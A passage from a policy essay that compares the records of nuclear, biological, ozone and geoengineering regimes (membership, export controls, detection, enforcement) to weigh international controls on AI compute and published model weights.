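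Export controls may also weaken over time. R. Scott Kemp of MIT studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as once state-of-the-art tools became ordinary. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of them did not go on to build weapons because they valued good relations with other countries more. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp adds that secret centrifuge plants are extremely hard to detect, and suggests that institutions should focus on why states want the bomb.

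Kemp's conclusion seems too strong for countries like Libya, which could not run a competent research programme and had to order a whole factory. Controls still made that factory slow and expensive to obtain, though they mattered much less to states with good engineers of their own.

### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

The low number of nuclear states does not prove that the NPT worked, because states chose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb gives up little by signing, but is still counted as a success for the treaty.

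Suppose that 20 of 100 states want the bomb, and that a treaty changes nobody's mind. All 80 uninterested states join, along with 10 of the 20 that want it. Ten of the 90 members (11 per cent) then pursue a bomb, compared with all ten outsiders. This comparison makes the treaty look extremely effective, even though the difference comes entirely from which states joined.

Researchers have tried to separate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect from differences between the states that join and those that don't. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most careful study, published in 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu matched members with non-members that were similar in other ways, including how likely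 they were to ratify. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

That is a large difference, and Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse it. But the most important factor is whether a state wants a bomb, and a state that secretly wants one has every reason to hide it. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. CSIS concludes that the question may be impossible to settle with statistics.

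Economists and political scientists have also debated whether monetary agreements constrain the countries that join them. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules may not restrict certain foreign payments. Beth Simmons estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein estimated 13 points and attributed the difference to selection, meaning that the countries that accepted Article VIII were already less likely to impose restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the gap came from other statistical choices. When they changed only the correction for selection in von Stein's model, the estimated effect for countries that had just lifted their restrictions fell from 13.7 points to 9.8.

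Simmons and Hopkins also argue that a treaty can select careful governments and still restrain them later. A government that joins in good faith may be tempted to cheat ten years later, when it has more of its reputation at stake. Some governments change their behaviour before joining so that they can comply, and a simple comparison of behaviour before and after joining misses that effect.

Pressure from powerful states is another possible explanation. Bell et al. (2023) credit American policy with much of the success, including sanctions, leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes, and persuasion of states that were reluctant to sign. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* stresses cooperation between the superpowers. These explanations overlap with the treaty's own role. After India's test, the United States and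 Canada threatened to withhold nuclear supplies from states that did not ratify the treaty, which helped to increase its membership.

Enforcement has also been uneven. *Enforcement*, a chapter of Jeffrey Kaplow's book *Signing Away the Bomb*, finds that a violator is less likely to face costly punishment if it belongs to more of the nuclear nonproliferation regime's agreements. Other governments may reasonably take membership as a sign of good intentions, but a violator could exploit that assumption.

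Compliance with an AI agreement would deserve the same scepticism. If six developers that already keep their best weights private promise never to publish them, they will probably all keep the promise. That would be very little evidence that the promise could stop a developer that wanted to publish.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly as many members as the NPT. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a verification system, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

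The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme mainly from scientists who began defecting in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the work. Nobody imposed any formal penalty. Almost universal membership did not stop a determined state from cheating for nearly two decades.

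The Australia Group, a club of supplier countries, began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its 42 member countries and the EU keep shared lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, such as large fermenters, and require licenses to export them. The lists are useful, since Iraq legally bought anthrax strains from an American collection in the 1980s. But their effect is limited because vaccine makers also need fermenters, and pathogens occur in nature and multiply on their own.

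Individuals can also avoid a club's controls by finding what they need in their own country. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill because of the cult's mistakes, which included using a harmless vaccine strain. No treaty or export control had played a part. The authorities understood what had happened only after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

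The newest barrier is DNA-synthesis screening, which remains largely voluntary. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 sent them. The suppliers had broken no law. The fragments were harmless separately, and making a virus from them would have taken considerable skill, but the test suggests that a voluntary system can stop very little even when it has many members.

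### The ozone layer: trade penalties and a breach found in the air

Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments report how much of these chemicals their countries produce, import and export. Members of the protocol may not trade the chemicals with non-members, and the protocol also provides for bans on products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes.

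The trade measures served two purposes, which Barrett distinguishes in his work on climate treaties. They stopped production from moving to countries outside the agreement, and they made staying outside unattractive. Ideally, the threat of trade restrictions persuades every country to join, so nobody has to carry it out. Barrett warns that a threat must be severe enough to matter, but that more severe threats are harder to believe, and that a target may retaliate if it thinks the demand is illegitimate. The threat was easier to believe for CFCs than it would be for a whole economy's carbon emissions, because the chemicals were a small part of world trade and large manufacturers had substitutes they wanted to sell.

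The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Members had agreed to end its production by 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) used measurements from remote stations to show that emissions had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 per cent.

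Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. There were too few stations elsewhere to find the rest.

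Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, closed illegal production and improved monitoring. By 2019, world emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average before the increase. Other members did not need to impose trade penalties. Embarrassing evidence was apparently enough, because China had accepted the rule and had power over its own companies. But universal membership had not prevented the breach, which had gone on for about six years before scientists reported it.

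### Solar geoengineering: cheap action and thin rules

Solar geoengineering is the closest of these cases to Weitzman's free driver, because one fairly wealthy state could cool the whole planet by itself. It also has the weakest rules. A 2010 decision by the members of the UN biodiversity convention invites governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision makes an exception, which Parson quotes, for small, controlled experiments. It is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

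Rules for the sea are slightly stronger. Some companies hoped to remove carbon dioxide by spreading iron in the ocean to make plankton grow, an idea that tempts private actors much as solar geoengineering does. In 2008 the members of two linked treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention and the London Protocol, agreed that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate research. Four years later a private venture spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich material off western Canada. Canadian officials investigated, and in 2013 the protocol's members adopted an amendment that would make the restriction binding. Two thirds of them must accept it before it takes effect, and by 2025 only a handful had done so.

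That amendment would not cover releases from balloons. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico and sold "cooling credits" to customers who wanted to offset their emissions. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, and the company carried on in the United States. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but the episode is an example of one country's ban moving an activity to another.

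Lloyd and Oppenheimer (2014), in *On the Design of an International Governance Framework for Geoengineering*, propose a formal regime that would start small. The first members would include states able to deploy geoengineering and representatives of regions vulnerable to climate change. They would agree to a temporary moratorium, do research together and have equal votes and vetoes. The group would later admit more states and take on firmer legal duties. Lloyd and Oppenheimer think states would join to have a voice in later decisions and to share scientific information.

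They expect a small group to agree more easily because its members would want more similar things. They also argue that the group could work without a large, wealthy state, as long as that state did not start spraying. That argument is reasonable for a technology that nobody is yet using on a large scale. It would be less reassuring for open-weight AI, because developers in some of the states most likely to stay outside already publish models.

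### Scarcity, detection and reach

Three features help to explain why these regimes have such different records. The table includes AI compute and published weights for comparison.

| Case | Is there a scarce physical input? | Can others detect its use? | Can states reach the actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Often, through traces, tests and spies | Yes, mostly governments and companies |
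| Biological weapons | No, pathogens multiply | Poorly, since an attack can look like a natural outbreak | Laboratories and suppliers, but not every individual |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Partly, since small plants can make them | Yes, in the air, though it may take years | Yes, manufacturers |
| Solar geoengineering | Partly, since particles are cheap but large programmes need aircraft | Yes, at any scale that matters | Usually, because spraying has to continue |
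| AI compute for large training runs | Yes, advanced chips | Usually, for large sites | Yes, companies and data-centre owners |
| Published weights | No, copying costs almost nothing | Publication yes, private use rarely | Developers, but few of the users |

The nuclear weapons and ozone regimes have the better records. Both combined nearly universal membership with economic pressure, which came from suppliers in the nuclear case and from trade bans in the ozone case. The nuclear suppliers' group could not stop A. Q. Khan from using countries outside it. Without inspections, the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop a member from breaking it. None of the four regimes gives good evidence that a universal promise or a supplier club is enough alone.

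Selection also weakens this comparison. Governments may have accepted strict rules on CFCs because substitutes made compliance cheap, and refused inspections for biology because inspectors would have found little. Easy problems would then lead to both strong regimes and good results. With only four cases, we cannot separate the effect of a regime's design from the effect of its task's difficulty.

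### Chips are partly like centrifuges

The nuclear case is the closest match for AI compute. A few suppliers can attach conditions to something others need, inspectors can visit large sites, and a wider group can take on a duty to stop smuggling, as Resolution 1540 requires for weapons. Khan's network suggests that the wider duty matters. So does the case of Megaspeed, which was accused of helping restricted chips reach China and was based in Singapore rather than in one of the countries that make them.

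The comparison between centrifuges and AI chips fails in several ways. Businesses everywhere buy AI chips for ordinary work, while a plant full of centrifuges has few innocent explanations. A developer can also rent chips in another country over the internet and take home the weights, which isn't possible with centrifuges. Better algorithms could make a fixed limit on training compute useless in a few years, much faster than the two decades Kemp thinks it took for the barrier to centrifuges to disappear.

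Trade penalties like those in the Montreal Protocol could also support a rule on compute. But no harmless substitute does everything a powerful chip does, so a state would give up far more by accepting limits on compute than it did by replacing its refrigerants.

### Weights can be copied, and the other dangers mostly cannot

Khan's network also supplied information, which is more like a file of model weights. It gave Libya documents for a Chinese nuclear warhead, including drawings of 95 to 97 per cent of the design. Albright and Hinderstein report that these would have allowed Libya to make most of the parts with high confidence that they would work. Libya still had no bomb, because it lacked enriched uranium and never received all the centrifuges it needed to make it.

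Published weights leave the user much less to obtain, because someone who downloads a model needs only suitable hardware to run it. Nuclear experience therefore supports controlling the machines that train a model much more than it supports controlling the people who run it.

The ozone and geoengineering cases fail as comparisons for a different reason. Stopping those activities eventually reduces the harm, whereas published model weights stay in circulation. When Chinese factories stopped using CFC-11, emissions fell. If a country stopped spraying particles, their effects would soon end too, although sudden warming could follow.

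Of the things earlier regimes tried to control, a pathogen is most like a model file, since anyone with a sample and some skill can grow more of it. But growing and spreading a pathogen safely takes a laboratory and practice, and the disease may come back to infect the country that released it. Copying a file takes no skill, storing it takes no special care, and an attacker can choose whom to target with it. Given the record of the Biological Weapons Convention, it would be risky to rely on promises not to misuse such a file in secret.

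A ban on publication would be easier to enforce than a ban on secret weapons work, because the developer is usually a known company under some government's control, like the foam makers in Shandong. But China could order the foam makers to stop after six years and still repair much of the damage, whereas a government would have to stop a developer before it uploaded the weights.
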